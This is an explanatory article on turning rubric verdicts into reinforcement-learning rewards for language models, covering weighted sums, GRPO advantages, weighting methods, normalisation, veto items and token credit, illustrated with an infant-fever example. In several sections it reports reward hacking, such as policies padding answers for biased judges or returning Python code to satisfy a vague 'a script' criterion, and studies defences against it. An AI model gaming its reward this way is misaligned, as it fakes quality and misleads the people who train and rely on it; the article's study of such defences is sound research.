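# Turning rubric scores into rewards for training language models: vetoes, changing weights and token-level credit

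## How a rubric becomes a training signal

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading an answer. Developers of large language models use rubrics to test their models and, increasingly, to train them. In training, the model answers a question, a second model checks the answer against each criterion, and a training algorithm uses the results to change the first model slightly. The algorithm needs numbers that determine which text to make more likely, so developers must choose how to convert the separate results into those numbers, and their choice affects what the model learns.

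### The training loop

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and samples one. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it acts as a rule for choosing the next token given the text so far. In each round of reinforcement learning, the policy answers a prompt, such as a question, and a grader gives the answer a number called the reward. An optimiser then adjusts the policy's parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities, to make high-reward text more likely. The round repeats with other prompts, often many thousands of times.

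Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, boils the adjustment down to one line:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy, $a_t$ for the token it chose at step $t$ and $s_t$ for the text before that token. The gradient term on the right is the direction to move the parameters to make the token more likely. $\Psi_t$ is a number that measures how good the choice was. The update makes the token more likely if $\Psi_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the effect grows with the magnitude of $\Psi_t$. Reward design is mostly deciding how to compute $\Psi_t$.

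### Why grade with a rubric

For mathematics and programming, the reward can come from a program that compares the final answer with the known one or runs the code against tests. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, credits much of the recent progress in reasoning models to such rewards, because a fixed rule is harder to exploit than a learned grader and so permits longer training runs. But developers can use these rewards only where a fixed rule can check the answer. According to *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026), many open-ended tasks have no automatic verifier of overall quality, several requirements that an answer must meet jointly, and more than one valid answer. Giving medical advice to a worried parent is an example of such a task.

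Before rubrics, the usual solution to this problem was a reward model, a network that learns to score answers from people's choices between pairs of them. Wolfe points out that this requires many such choices, that a single preference label combines every aspect of quality, and that the network may learn to score answers by their length or formatting. Another option is to ask a strong language model to rate each answer from 1 to 10, without training a reward model. Such a judge is also biased, including toward long answers and answers it wrote itself. A policy that trains against it for long enough may learn to pad its answers to get higher scores. Researchers call this reward hacking, where the measured reward goes up without the improvement it was meant to measure.

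A rubric replaces a broad question, such as "How good is this answer?", with narrower ones, such as "Does the answer tell the parent to seek urgent care now?", which leave the judge less room for interpretation. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric by four properties: its criteria are written in plain language, explicitly organised, split into independent units and designed so that different graders can check them and agree. In the finest-grained rubrics, the judge marks each criterion as either met or not met. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that narrower questions help. In its tests, judges of every size picked the better of two medical answers more often with a rubric than without one. Judgements can still be wrong, because the judge is a language model and a rubric can leave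 out something that matters.

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trace the use of rubrics as training signals to Constitutional AI (2022), which used written principles to guide AI feedback, and Rule Based Rewards (2024), which turned natural-language safety rules directly into rewards. In the same years, researchers working on process supervision graded individual reasoning steps instead of whole answers.

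With a rubric in hand, the commonest way to a reward is a weighted sum. The judge, which may be a model or a program, gives a verdict on each criterion: 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it does not. Each criterion carries a weight for its importance. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) writes the reward of answer $i$ as

$$r_i = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_{i,j}}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

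where $z_{i,j}$ is the verdict on criterion $j$ and $w_j$ its weight. Criteria that describe faults can have negative weights; these subtract from the top of the fraction and do not enter the bottom, so an answer with every merit and no fault scores exactly 1. If the rubric has a single criterion, "the final answer is correct", the formula gives back the reward of an exact checker. Scoring the criteria separately and adding them up in this way is additive aggregation. In holistic aggregation the judge reads the whole rubric at once and returns one overall score.

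### From rewards to advantages

Training should encourage an answer that earns a reward of 0.7 if the policy usually earns 0.4 on that prompt, but discourage it if the policy usually earns 0.9. Training methods therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the policy's usual reward on the prompt, from the answer's reward. The difference is called the advantage. As Lambert explains, a baseline that does not depend on the answer in question makes updates less noisy without changing their average.

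The established method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second network that predicts the eventual reward at each token. *DeepSeekMath (2024)* objects that this network is typically about as large as the policy, which costs memory and computing time, and that it is hard to train well when only the last token of an answer receives a reward. Its replacement, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, does without the second network. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and this group supplies its own baseline. In a group of $G$ answers the advantage of answer $i$ is

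$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

that is, the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question; groups of 8 or 16 are common. Implementations often add a tiny constant to the denominator so that it never reaches zero.

Because answers are rewarded relative to others in their group, a group whose answers all get the same score contributes nothing to training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that if a reward function gives most answers in a group the same score, their advantages shrink toward zero, however many of those answers were wrong. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give an exact formula for right-or-wrong rewards. If $k$ of $G$ answers are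 right, the update is the difference between the average gradient of the right answers and that of the wrong ones, multiplied by $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. For a group of eight, that factor is 0.5 when four answers are right, 0.33 when one is, and zero when all eight are right or all eight are wrong. On a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates, they put the share of groups of eight with a factor of zero at 44 per cent. A rubric with several weighted criteria allows many more than two scores, so groups in which every answer scores the same should be rarer. But it also introduces ties between answers that differ in ways a reader would care about.

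The advantages then enter the quantity that GRPO maximises:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big)\right]$$

The inner sum runs over the $|o_i|$ tokens of answer $o_i$. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability the updated policy gives token $t$, divided by the probability that token had when the answer was generated. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio further once it has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from 1 in the direction the advantage favours. The last term, with strength $\beta$, penalises drift from a fixed reference copy of the model.

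The ratio has a subscript $t$ but the advantage does not. Lambert's lecture slides describe this as combining a per-token ratio with a sequence-level advantage. Under GRPO, every token of an answer normally receives the same advantage, whether it is part of the key recommendation or a comma. PPO, by contrast, estimates a separate advantage for each token. *FIPO* (2026), a paper from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, argues that a uniform advantage limits what GRPO can teach because critical steps and trivial tokens count equally.

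### A worked case

Suppose a parent writes that a four-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5 °C and asks what to do. NICE, which issues clinical guidelines for England, places any child under three months with a temperature of 38 °C or more in a high-risk group for serious illness, so above all, the answer should send the parent to urgent care. How the parent took the temperature also matters. NICE's *Fever in under 5s* advises using an electronic thermometer in the armpit for babies under four weeks, and from four weeks also accepts a chemical dot thermometer in the armpit or an infra-red ear thermometer.

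A rubric for this prompt could have four weighted criteria. C1 (weight 5) requires the answer to say that the parent should seek urgent care now, C2 (weight 2) covers how the parent took the temperature, C3 (weight 2) asks for a list of warning signs and C4 (weight 1) covers feeding. A further item, V, forbids recommending an unsafe medicine. V has no weight, and for the moment it plays no part in the reward. The policy writes four answers, A to D, and the judge returns these verdicts:

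| | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1: seek urgent care now | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C2: how the temperature was taken | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C3: warning signs | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C4: feeding | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| V: no unsafe medicine | none | respected | respected | violated | respected |
| Reward without V | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Advantage | | −0.86 | −0.86 | 1.59 | 0.12 |

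The weights add up to 10, so answer D, with C1 and C3, earns (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. The mean of the four rewards is 0.675 and their standard deviation about 0.205. Answer C therefore has an advantage of (1.0 − 0.675)/0.205, or about 1.59. (This divides the squared deviations by four, the number of answers. Software that divides by three gets −0.74, −0.74, 1.38 and 0.11, with the same order and signs.)

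Dividing by the standard deviation hides how far apart the rewards were. Rewards of 0.95, 0.95, 1.00 and 0.97 would produce the same four advantages, since the gaps and the standard deviation both shrink to a tenth. Dr. GRPO, a variant that Bay and Yearick discuss, omits the division, so the advantages for the original rewards would be −0.175, −0.175, 0.325 and 0.025. With or without the division, the ranking comes from the rubric's arithmetic and is bad in this example.

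Answers A and B get the same score. A only tells the parent to take the baby to urgent care. B covers thermometers, warning signs and feeding thoroughly but never tells the parent to go, which could be disastrous for a baby in a high-risk group. B's points on the lesser criteria (two, two and one) exactly make up for the five it loses by omitting urgent care. This is called compensation, and any weighted sum allows some of it. The training update discourages both answers equally, so it does not favor the one that gets the baby medical care.

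The unsafe answer, C, scores highest because it meets all four weighted criteria and loses no points for recommending an unsafe medicine. The other answers in the group are judged against it, so training makes C more likely and reinforces the acceptable answer D, at 0.12, only slightly by comparison.

Another problem is that every token in an answer receives the same number. The sentence in answer A that sends the parent to urgent care is the best thing in that answer, but the update makes each of its tokens less likely because A as a whole scored below the mean. In answer C, the unsafe recommendation about the medicine receives the same 1.59 as the rest of the answer. Such errors partly cancel across a group. If the answers were equally long and used the same wording for the same point, the urgent-care sentence would receive a total of about 0.9 from answers A, C and D, so it would still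 become more likely overall. The warning signs, in B, C and D, would also receive about 0.9, and the advice on thermometers and on feeding about 0.7 each. The unsafe recommendation appears only in C, the highest-scoring answer, and would receive the largest total, 1.6. Larger groups and many prompts would average out the errors that are due to chance, but they would not stop the unsafe recommendation from being reinforced as long as it does not affect the reward.

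### Where a designer can intervene

Most recent work on rubrics has focused on the criteria. *EvoRS* (2026) observes that newer methods write or revise criteria during training but generally leave the procedures that turn scores into rewards unchanged. A designer can change those procedures in three ways.

A designer could change the aggregation, the rule that combines the verdicts on an answer. The designer could make V a veto item, so that a violation cancels the credit answer C earned on other items, or could count C2 to C4 only in answers that meet C1.

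The weights can also change during training. Tian and colleagues point out that a policy learns unevenly, so its answers come to satisfy some criteria every time while other criteria still separate good answers from bad. Once all four answers send the parent to urgent care, C1 adds the same 0.5 to each reward, subtracting the mean removes it, and only C2 to C4 still affect the advantages. C1 is then a saturated criterion. A designer can plan for this with a weight schedule, which is fixed before training, or use adaptive weights, which the training program recomputes from what the policy currently gets right and wrong.

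The last place to adjust the training signal is credit assignment, which determines which tokens a reward or penalty acts on. It happens after aggregation and can leave an answer's total score unchanged. In answer C, the penalty for V would apply to the sentence that names the medicine, while the advice to go to urgent care would keep its credit.

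## Weighted sums and the choice of weights

In a weighted sum, missing a criterion lowers an answer's score by that criterion's share of the total weight, whatever else the answer contains. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) presents this as a strength, since an incomplete answer still earns some reward and most answers early in training are incomplete. With many equally weighted criteria, independent mistakes by the judge also tend to average out.

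A rubric can penalise a fault with a negative weight, which the usual formula leaves out of the denominator. If the unsafe medicine in the fever example has a weight of −3, answer C drops from 1.0 to 0.7, level with D. A designer can instead word the criterion positively ("avoids unsafe medicines"), give it a weight of +3 and divide by the sum of all the weights, now 13. The rewards of A to D are then 0.62, 0.62, 0.77 and 0.77 instead of 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7, but after GRPO's normalisation the advantages are −1, −1, 1 and 1 either way. The wording and the sign must agree, because the policy earns credit for the fault if the judge returns 1 when it finds the fault and the weight is positive.

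### Weights from importance labels

Later work often starts from the reward that Gunjal and colleagues tested. They had a language model write a rubric for each prompt, usually with a reference answer, and label each criterion essential, important, optional or pitfall. They set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls, which they worded positively. The data covered medicine and science, with about 20,000 prompts in each field and an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 16 answers per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

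They compared additive aggregation with holistic aggregation, in which the judge gave a rating from 1 to 10. One baseline used a 1-to-10 rating with no rubric, and another used a rating against the reference answer. Another variant applied the same four generic criteria to every prompt. They tested on HealthBench, which has 5,000 health conversations with physician-written criteria, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

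Holistic aggregation did best overall. It beat the rubric-free rating by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, in relative terms. Its lead over ratings against a reference answer was small, and generic criteria did worse than criteria written for the prompt. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others. Models trained with rubric-free ratings scored 23.9 per cent, those trained with ratings against a reference answer scored 31.7, and those trained with the holistic rubric reward scored 35.9. Using physicians' rubrics gave 34.8. Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer gave only 32.0, so much of the benefit seems to come from the information in the reference.

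GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the HealthBench gain may come from the policy learning to write answers that this model scores highly. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but harder to explain that way, because those answers are scored against an answer key.

The experiments give little evidence that the weights help. On the 1,000 test conversations, a policy trained with the full rubrics scored 37.2 per cent. Removing the importance labels gave 38.8, removing the pitfalls made no difference, and keeping only the essential criteria gave 34.9. Including more criteria seems to have helped more than weighting them. Gunjal and colleagues say that fixed weighted sums may be brittle and that the choice between additive and holistic aggregation depends on the application. The holistic judge may do better because it can give a very low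 score to a response that misses one essential criterion, which a sum with these weights cannot, but nobody tested this explanation. The judge's reward also has only ten possible values and no record of which criterion changed it.

### Weights from pairwise comparisons

A designer could also ask a language model to assign a weight to each criterion. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not All Criteria Matter* on six sets of answer pairs with known preferences. Compared with equal weights, the model's weights improved accuracy in picking the better answer by less than a percentage point on four sets and reduced it on the other two.

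Their alternative, importance-aware criteria weighting, only asks which of two criteria matters more for the prompt. The model compares every pair twice, in both orders, and a preference counts only if the two replies agree. The method records each preference as a fixed ratio $\alpha$, so that $a_{ij}=\alpha$ if criterion $i$ matters more than $j$, $1/\alpha$ if it matters less and 1 if neither wins. If the comparisons were perfectly consistent, every entry would equal the ratio of two weights, $w_i/w_j$, and the weights would solve

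$$A\,w=\lambda_{\max}\,w,\qquad \sum_j w_j=1$$

where $A$ is the table of comparisons and $\lambda_{\max}$ its largest eigenvalue. The same equation gives a compromise when the comparisons do not quite fit together. They rarely do, even without contradictions. If urgent care beats warning signs and warning signs beat feeding, the chained ratio of urgent care to feeding is $\alpha^2$, but the direct comparison says $\alpha$. The method measures the misfit from the gap between $\lambda_{\max}$ and the number of criteria. If the gap is too large, the model compares all the pairs again with its earlier reasons in view.

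Suppose that in the fever rubric the model ranks urgent care above everything else, the thermometer and the warning signs equally, and feeding last. With $\alpha=2$ the weights are about 0.40, 0.23, 0.23 and 0.14. Answer A, which only sends the parent to urgent care, then gets 0.40, while answer B, which covers everything except urgent care, gets 0.60. This result is worse than the tie under the hand-set weights. With $\alpha=3$ urgent care gets 0.49 and B still scores slightly higher; with $\alpha=4$ it gets 0.55 and A scores higher. The comparisons establish the order of importance, but the designer determines how much that order affects the reward by choosing $\alpha$.

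On the six benchmarks, the method chose the better answer more often than equal weights did. For example, it did so 79.5 per cent of the time on RubricBench, compared with 77.1 for equal weights, and 76.2 per cent on Precise-IF, compared with 72.0. The researchers chose $\alpha$ and the misfit threshold separately for each benchmark, which may have inflated these figures, although accuracy was fairly stable when $\alpha$ was 2 or more.

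They also trained policies with the resulting rewards. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 16.71 per cent before training, 19.07 after training with equal weights and 23.54 with the derived weights. (AlpacaEval has a judge model compare a policy's answers with another model's, and the length control corrects for the judge's preference for long ones.) They report these gains as improvements of 14.12 and 40.87 per cent relative to the policy before training. The derived weights therefore added about 4.5 points, or 23 per cent, over equal weights. The corresponding gains were 3.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 2.7 for Qwen3-4B.

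A rubric with ten criteria needs 90 comparisons per round, but the model makes them once per prompt, not for every answer. Overlap is a harder problem, because three criteria that describe the same merit may tie with one another and each get full weight. RRD-WU, one of the rival methods compared, lowers the weights of criteria whose verdicts are correlated. It was the strongest competitor in the ranking tests, even though it does not take importance into account.

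### Verdicts as evidence of one quality

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, drop the sum. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, borrows from educational testing, where the questions in an exam serve as evidence about a student's ability. Each answer $i$ has a hidden quality $q_i$. Each criterion $j$ has a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which says how sharply the chance of meeting the criterion rises with quality:

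$$\Pr(z_{i,j}=1\mid q_i)=\Phi\big(a_j(q_i-b_j)\big)$$

Here $z_{i,j}$ is the verdict and $\Phi$ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An answer whose quality equals $b_j$ has an even chance of meeting the criterion. The reward is the quality that best explains all the verdicts on the answer, given a prior belief that qualities follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$:

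$$r_i=\arg\max_q\left[\sum_j \log \Pr(z_{i,j}\mid q)-\frac{q^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]$$

A small network estimates $a_j$ and $b_j$ from the prompt and the text of the criterion, and the training program keeps updating the network on new verdicts. The reward does not use the importance points in the rubric.

A sum with equal weights over three criteria gives one third to any answer that meets only one. If the criteria have difficulties −1, 0 and 1, all with discrimination 1, and $\sigma=1$, the model gives −0.25 to an answer that meets only the hardest and −0.34 to one that meets only the easiest. But among answers that meet two, the one that misses the hardest gets 0.34 and the one that misses the easiest gets 0.25, because failing an easy criterion is surprising in an otherwise good answer. The method can thus separate answers that a sum would tie. In the paper that introduced it, the method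 left between 2 and 58 per cent fewer tied pairs, depending on the policy and data.

All this assumes that the criteria are monotone indicators of a shared target, meaning that a better answer is more likely to meet each of them. A rubric with criteria for both brevity and full detail breaks that assumption. The model also assumes that verdicts are independent once quality is fixed. Yazdani and colleagues found that quality accounted for 73 to 85 per cent of the statistical dependence between pairs of verdicts, and that much of the remainder was in pairs with similar wording.

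Averaged over four datasets, the Qwen3.5-4B policy met 75.1 per cent of criteria, against 73.4 per cent with GRPO on the ordinary weighted sum. The difference was −0.2 points for Qwen3.5-2B and +0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each condition had a single training run, so chance could explain much of a 1.7-point gain that appears with only one of three policies. The reduction in judging looks more useful. The model can pick the criteria whose verdicts should be most informative, and with only half the criteria judged, the Qwen3.5-4B policy finished within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with full judging.

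### Normalising each criterion before the sum

GRPO adds up the verdicts and then normalises the total within the group. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, reverse the order, an approach they call group reward-decoupled normalization. They normalise each reward within the group, then apply the weights and add:

$$A_i=\sum_j w_j\,\frac{z_{i,j}-\operatorname{mean}(z_{1,j},\dots,z_{G,j})}{\operatorname{std}(z_{1,j},\dots,z_{G,j})}$$

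A final normalisation across the whole batch of prompts keeps the advantages on a steady scale. The smallest example has two answers and two yes-or-no rewards. If one answer earns both rewards and the other earns neither, GRPO assigns advantages of 0.71 and −0.71, the same as if the first answer had earned only one. When each reward is normalised separately, the answer that earns both gets 1.41.

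The change also shifts influence between criteria. If $k$ of $G$ answers meet a criterion, meeting it is worth $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and missing it $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$, before weighting. For a group of eight:

| Answers that meet the criterion | Value of meeting it | Value of missing it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 3.02 |
| 2 of 8 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 2.31 |
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
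| 7 of 8 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 3.02 |

Suppose four of the eight answers list warning signs, one answer gives feeding advice, and the two criteria have equal weights. In a plain sum, an answer with only the warning signs ties with the answer that has only the feeding advice. If each criterion is normalised separately before summing, the first scores 1.00 − 0.38 = 0.62 and the second scores −1.00 + 2.65 = 1.65. Feeding advice gains influence because only one answer includes it. A criterion that only one answer misses gains just as much, as the table shows.

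This can help, as in the original fever group, where only B fails to mention urgent care. With weights of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, separate normalisation gives A −0.36, B −0.45, C 0.70 and D 0.10, so A now ranks above B. But a rare outcome isn't necessarily an important one, and a policy that seldom mentions feeding would be pushed just as strongly to mention it.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on tool calling, mathematics and programming with two or three rewards, not on rubrics. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with it to call tools averaged 32.8 per cent accuracy over five runs, against 30.2 with GRPO, and formatted 80.7 per cent of its output correctly, against 76.3. When they changed GRPO only by leaving out its division by the standard deviation, none of the output had the right format.

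Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, applied the idea to rubrics. While training on chat prompts, they saw the total rubric reward rise as scores on the conciseness criteria fell. Few criteria dealt with conciseness, so the total could rise even when responses failed them. Their method sorts the criteria into a few dimensions, such as factual reliability and communication style, normalises each dimension within the group and averages the dimensions with equal weight. The designer's weights then apply only within a dimension. With Qwen3-4B, the average score late in training was 72.5 on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard v2.0, compared with 67.4 for the ordinary weighted sum, and 49.7 on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 40.7. On HealthBench the gain was 1.9 points, about the same as from dropping criteria at random, possibly because the medical rubrics already spread their weight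 more evenly. The total rubric reward rose about equally fast under both methods, but the conciseness scores stayed higher late in training with the equal weighting of dimensions.

Separate normalisation also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly passes one answer in a group of eight that all deserve to fail, that answer gets a normalised score of 2.65 on the criterion. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) therefore leaves out criteria on which the judge is unreliable, the scores barely differ or too few verdicts are usable. It also clips each normalised score at plus or minus 5, which has no effect in a group of eight, where no score can exceed 2.65. *MatrixReward* (2026) divides each criterion's scores by their Euclidean norm. With yes-or-no verdicts, meeting a criterion that $k$ answers meet then adds $1/\sqrt{k}$ before weighting, so a criterion gains influence when few answers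 meet it, but not when few answers miss it. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), methods that stretch partial scores to fill a fixed range could give full credit to the least bad answer in a group where every answer fails an essential criterion. The paper's own rescaling never moves a whole group across the pass mark.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, give another reason for caution when the judge returns a continuous score, such as its confidence that a criterion holds. A criterion's influence is then its weight times the average gap between the judge's scores for answers that meet it and answers that do not. If the judge's scores separate answers less clearly on urgent care than on feeding, urgent care counts for less relative to feeding than the weights imply. Dividing each criterion's scores by its gap made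 ranking worse in one test. With Mistral-7B as judge, it cut the share of groups in fully correct order from 75.3 to 70.3 per cent on one dataset, partly because dividing by a small gap also enlarges the noise. Clipping extreme scores worked better, both for ranking and as a training reward.

Fan and colleagues also report that using a benchmark's official importance weights lowered this accuracy in four of ten settings. But they defined the correct order by how many criteria each answer meets, so the test could hardly have favoured unequal weights.

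Liu and colleagues provide better evidence that weights can fail to set priorities. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. Keeping answers short was much easier than getting them right, and the model learned to keep them short first. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers ran over the limit. They clearly ran over more often only when the weight was cut to 0.25. Control over priorities improved when a short answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct.

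### Buying back a missed criterion

Gunjal and colleagues tell the model that writes their rubrics that an answer missing an essential criterion is "invalid", but a weighted sum can still give such an answer a high reward. One medical prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. Its rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, and the category weights add up to 5.3. An answer that recommends the wrong dose but meets every other criterion earns 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. One that gives the right dose but neither explains why the first dose is partial nor uses the patient's blood values earns 0.74, so training on these rewards would favour the wrong dose.

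Larger weights help only up to a point, because a criterion outweighs all the others combined only if it has more than half the total weight, and only one criterion in a rubric can have that. Rubric Response Theory also lets other criteria make up for a missed one, because every further criterion that an answer meets raises its inferred quality. Normalising criteria separately makes the penalty for a missed criterion vary from group to group, but other criteria can still offset it. If most answers in a group miss the critical criterion in the same way, the most thorough of them can still earn a positive advantage, and training then makes that answer more likely.

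## Veto items that cancel the reward

Weights alone cannot stop a thorough answer from making up for a missed critical criterion. A veto item can, because violating it cancels the credit earned on the others. The simplest form multiplies the weighted sum by the verdicts on the veto items:

$$r_i^{\text{veto}} = r_i \prod_{v\in\mathcal V} z_{i,v}$$

Here $r_i$ is the weighted sum for answer $i$, $\mathcal V$ is the set of veto items, and $z_{i,v}$ is 1 if the answer respects item $v$ and 0 if it violates it. A single violation makes the product zero. If every criterion is a veto item, the reward is all-or-nothing.

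### The fever answers under a veto

The table shows the fever example first with V, the ban on unsafe medicines, as the only veto item, and then with C1, the instruction to seek urgent care, as a second.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, weighted sum only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Advantage | −0.86 | −0.86 | 1.59 | 0.12 |
| Reward, veto on V | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 |
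| Advantage | 0.29 | 0.29 | −1.64 | 1.06 |
| Reward, veto on V and C1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Advantage | 0.65 | −0.97 | −0.97 | 1.30 |

With a veto on V, the unsafe answer C goes from best to worst, and D now has clearly the highest reward. But B, which never sends the parent to urgent care, now has a positive advantage. Its reward is still 0.5, but C's fall lowered the group's mean from 0.675 to 0.425.

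The veto has a worse effect on individual sentences. Under the plain weighted sum, the sentence about urgent care received a total of about 0.9 from answers A, C and D. With the veto on V, it receives 0.29 − 1.64 + 1.06 = −0.29, because C contains that sentence and the penalty for the medicine falls on every token of C. If the answers are again equally long and use the same wording, training makes the advice to seek urgent care slightly less likely.

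Making C1 a veto item as well fixes this. B drops to zero, and the urgent-care sentence receives a total of 0.97. But B and C now tie, even though B omits vital advice and C recommends something dangerous.

An answer with a violation loses all the reward it would otherwise have earned, so C loses 1.0, while an answer that covered only feeding would lose 0.1 for recommending the same medicine. A second violation doesn't lower the reward further, and fixing only one of two violations doesn't raise it. The formula also works as intended only if the weighted sum is never negative. In a rubric with negative weights, a bad answer might score −0.2, and a violation would raise its reward to 0, because the score is multiplied by zero. A designer can avoid this by setting negative sums to zero first or by cancelling only positive credit.

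### Vetoes against reward hacking

*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example, a training framework called Rubicon in which failure on a critical dimension can cancel the rewards from all the others. One such dimension is a rubric for detecting reward hacking. In the first training runs, the policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. The researchers examined answers with suspiciously high rewards, sorted the exploits into recurring patterns and used these to write the rubric for later runs. They report that training then became more stable and could continue for longer, without the sudden jumps in reward that had made further training useless.

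Rubicon also includes a milder limit on compensation, called saturation-aware aggregation, in which a better score in one dimension earns less and less beyond some threshold. This is unrelated to saturated criteria. Huang and colleagues describe the idea in words, but a simple cap illustrates it. Suppose a judge scores accuracy and tone from 0 to 10. An answer with 10 for tone and 4 for accuracy ties with an answer that gets 7 for both, because each totals 14. If no dimension can contribute more than 7, the first answer's total drops to 11 and the second's stays at 14. The cap limits how much good tone can make up for poor accuracy, without letting any one dimension cancel the reward. It has no effect on a single yes-or-no criterion, which has no surplus to cap.

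Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on about 5,000 examples, drawing on a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics. The model's average on seven benchmarks of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following rose from 65.3 to 70.5, while DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, averaged 68.1. Its score on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, fell by 1.9 points. The original and finished models differ in training data, rubrics, two phases of training and every aggregation technique, so we can't tell from these results how much the veto contributed. Huang and colleagues also report more stable training after adding the defence rubric, but subtracting points for each detected trick, instead of cancelling the reward, might have worked as well.

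*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares a veto with ordinary averaging, using rubrics that change during training. GPT-4.1 wrote reference answers to 9,000 prompts in advance. At each training step, a judge compares the policy's highest-scoring answer to a prompt with the reference answer. If the judge finds that the policy exploited a loophole, it rewrites the criterion or adds one that forbids the trick, and the resulting criterion is a veto item. For example, when a user wanted a sports broadcast script but the rubric required only "a script", the policy returned Python code. The judge added a criterion that the script must be a sports broadcast and not a program. If the judge finds no exploit, it turns the most important difference in quality between the two answers into an ordinary criterion.

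The reward is the share of all criteria that an answer meets, multiplied by the verdicts on the veto items. The share includes the veto items, so respecting them also earns a little credit. To isolate the effect of the veto, Li and colleagues switched off the ordinary new criteria and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base with GRPO twice, once with the anti-hacking criteria as vetoes and once with the same kind of criteria averaged into the reward. The table gives scores on Arena-Hard 2.0, InfoBench, which tests instruction following, and FollowBench, where the score is the share of prompts on which the model satisfies every constraint.

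| Training reward | Arena-Hard 2.0 | InfoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 2.0 | 81.2 | 62.8 |
| Anti-hacking criteria averaged in | 3.4 | 80.8 | 63.4 |
| Anti-hacking criteria as vetoes | 5.3 | 82.9 | 64.4 |
| Vetoes, but no reference answer for the judge | 4.4 | 77.4 | 59.3 |
| Full method | 10.7 | 83.9 | 68.5 |

The veto beat averaging by a small margin, one to two points on each benchmark, and Li and colleagues repeated training with other random seeds only for the full method. The two runs also differed in their rubrics as well as the formula, because the judge writes new criteria in response to each policy's answers. Most of the full method's lead on Arena-Hard seems to come from the ordinary new criteria, since training with them and no vetoes scored 9.3.

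The run without reference answers shows how a veto can go wrong. The judge had to recognise hacking unaided, and the policy did worse on InfoBench and FollowBench than with the fixed rubric. Li and colleagues had two stronger models check all of the judge's decisions about hacking. Both agreed with 95.2 per cent of those made with a reference answer, but with only 65.3 per cent of those made without one. A mistaken veto item can do more harm than a mistaken criterion in an average of ten, because it can cancel the reward for a good answer. The audit covered the decision to add a criterion, but not how often the judge later misapplied a sound one.

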